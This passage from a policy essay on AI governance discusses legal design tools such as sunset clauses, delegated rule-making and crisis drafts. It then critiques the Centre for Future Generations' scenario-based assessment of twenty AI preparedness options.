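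Governments could also give officials discretion instead of setting a precise trigger. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* notes that existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act, don't specify what information should lead officials to revise them, and suggests this may be better than trying to foresee every case. Discretion avoids the risk of a badly chosen threshold, but it makes it easier for officials to do nothing. As a compromise, a law could require officials to act within ten days of a trigger or publish their reasons for not acting. It should also let them act without a trigger if they explain why.

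**Sunset clauses**, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, can win votes from people who doubt that the law is needed. But the law may expire before the danger arrives. In the earlier hazard model, dangerous capability has a 20% annual hazard, so a three-year law, like the federal duties and preemption in the June draft, would have a 55% chance of expiring first. Opponents need only block the renewal, and they can cite the quiet years as proof that the law isn't needed. The US ban on some semi-automatic weapons passed in 1994 and lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. A clause that required a vote, but kept the law in force until legislators chose to repeal it, would preserve the review without letting the law lapse by default.

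**Delegated rule-making** lets an agency fill in and update the details of a law. An earlier version of SB 1047 would have made its definition of a covered model easier to update, but this would have left companies less certain whether the law would later cover them. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure startups that it wouldn't.

An agency can adapt its rules only as far as the law allows. The EU's AI Office has broad discretion over which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, but the AI Act requires it to regulate models rather than companies, so it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one. In the United States, recent Supreme Court decisions have limited how much authority Congress can delegate. Flexible rules are also easier to abolish, as Biden's executive order on AI showed. And an agency needs people who understand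 the technology. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

**Drafts for a crisis** save time when legislators want to act quickly. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and officials had wanted some of its surveillance powers long before. A ready draft can become law quickly, but people may also use a crisis to get powers they already wanted. The public should therefore have a chance to criticize a draft for an AI emergency while nobody is frightened. Someone also has to update the draft's definitions every few months and check that the agency it names still exists.

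Even a well-written emergency power can fail if officials never practise using it. They could run exercises in which a company has to identify every running copy of a model and show that it can stop them. They could also use smaller powers regularly, such as ordering a company to answer questions, so that they have experience enforcing orders before an emergency.

### Twenty options in five futures

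The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, looked for policies that would work however AI develops. Its *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty options, from hiring AI experts at close to industry pay to building a "CERN for AI", a publicly governed research centre. CFG assessed the options against five possible futures. The table shows its verdicts on two of the options.

| Future | What happens | Unified EU capital market | Alliance with countries such as Britain and Japan |
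|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows | Valuable | Valuable |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Critical | Critical |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete for advantage | Critical | Essential |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads to cooperation | Important | Important |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own development | Essential | Moderate |

The approach is sensible for someone who doesn't trust any single forecast, but the test was less demanding than it might sound. Seven CFG staff members scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how well it would work in each future. They kept twenty of more than forty candidates, giving extra weight to those they were most confident about and those that appeared most often in their personal top tens. CFG says that this was expert judgement, not modelling, and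 that the scores are only indicative.

CFG built its scenarios from the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether a broad international safety agreement exists. Staff discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or less relevant to policy. For example, they ruled out a US-China arms race unless AI research had been automated, though governments might well start racing because they expected automation. They then grouped the remaining combinations into types. They stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face attack.

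CFG also used the five scenarios to help choose the options it then tested against them. An option designed with these scenarios in mind will tend to do well in all five. Outsiders could provide a harder test by writing new scenarios and scoring the same options without knowing which options CFG had selected.

CFG flagged an option as controversial only if at least three of the seven evaluators saw a serious downside or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about. If each evaluator independently had a 30% chance of noticing a real problem with an option, it would go unflagged about 65% of the time. Flagging an option did not remove it from the list.

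A bigger weakness is that CFG scored the options one by one, without accounting for how they depend on each other. The research centre, for instance, needs computing power that another option would supply. CFG itself writes that the options work as a system, and that carrying out only some of them risks more than a partial result. If governments adopt eight of the twenty, which is more realistic than adopting all of them, nobody knows whether those eight would still hold up in every future.

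"Robust" here also means good for Europe's strategic position, which is different from reducing the risk of catastrophe. A unified capital market might help European companies build frontier models, which could add a competitor to the race. A safety planner would have to score the options again by their effect on the risk of catastrophe, and would probably give Takeoff more weight than Plateau because more lives are at stake there.

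CFG's summary and conclusion each list six urgent measures, but only four appear in both. Hiring AI experts is in the summary's list but not the conclusion's. The omission looks like a mistake, since CFG says every other recommendation depends on having such people in government. Winter and Bullock, who started from different assumptions and wrote mostly about the United States, also consider recruitment the most important part of preparing to regulate.
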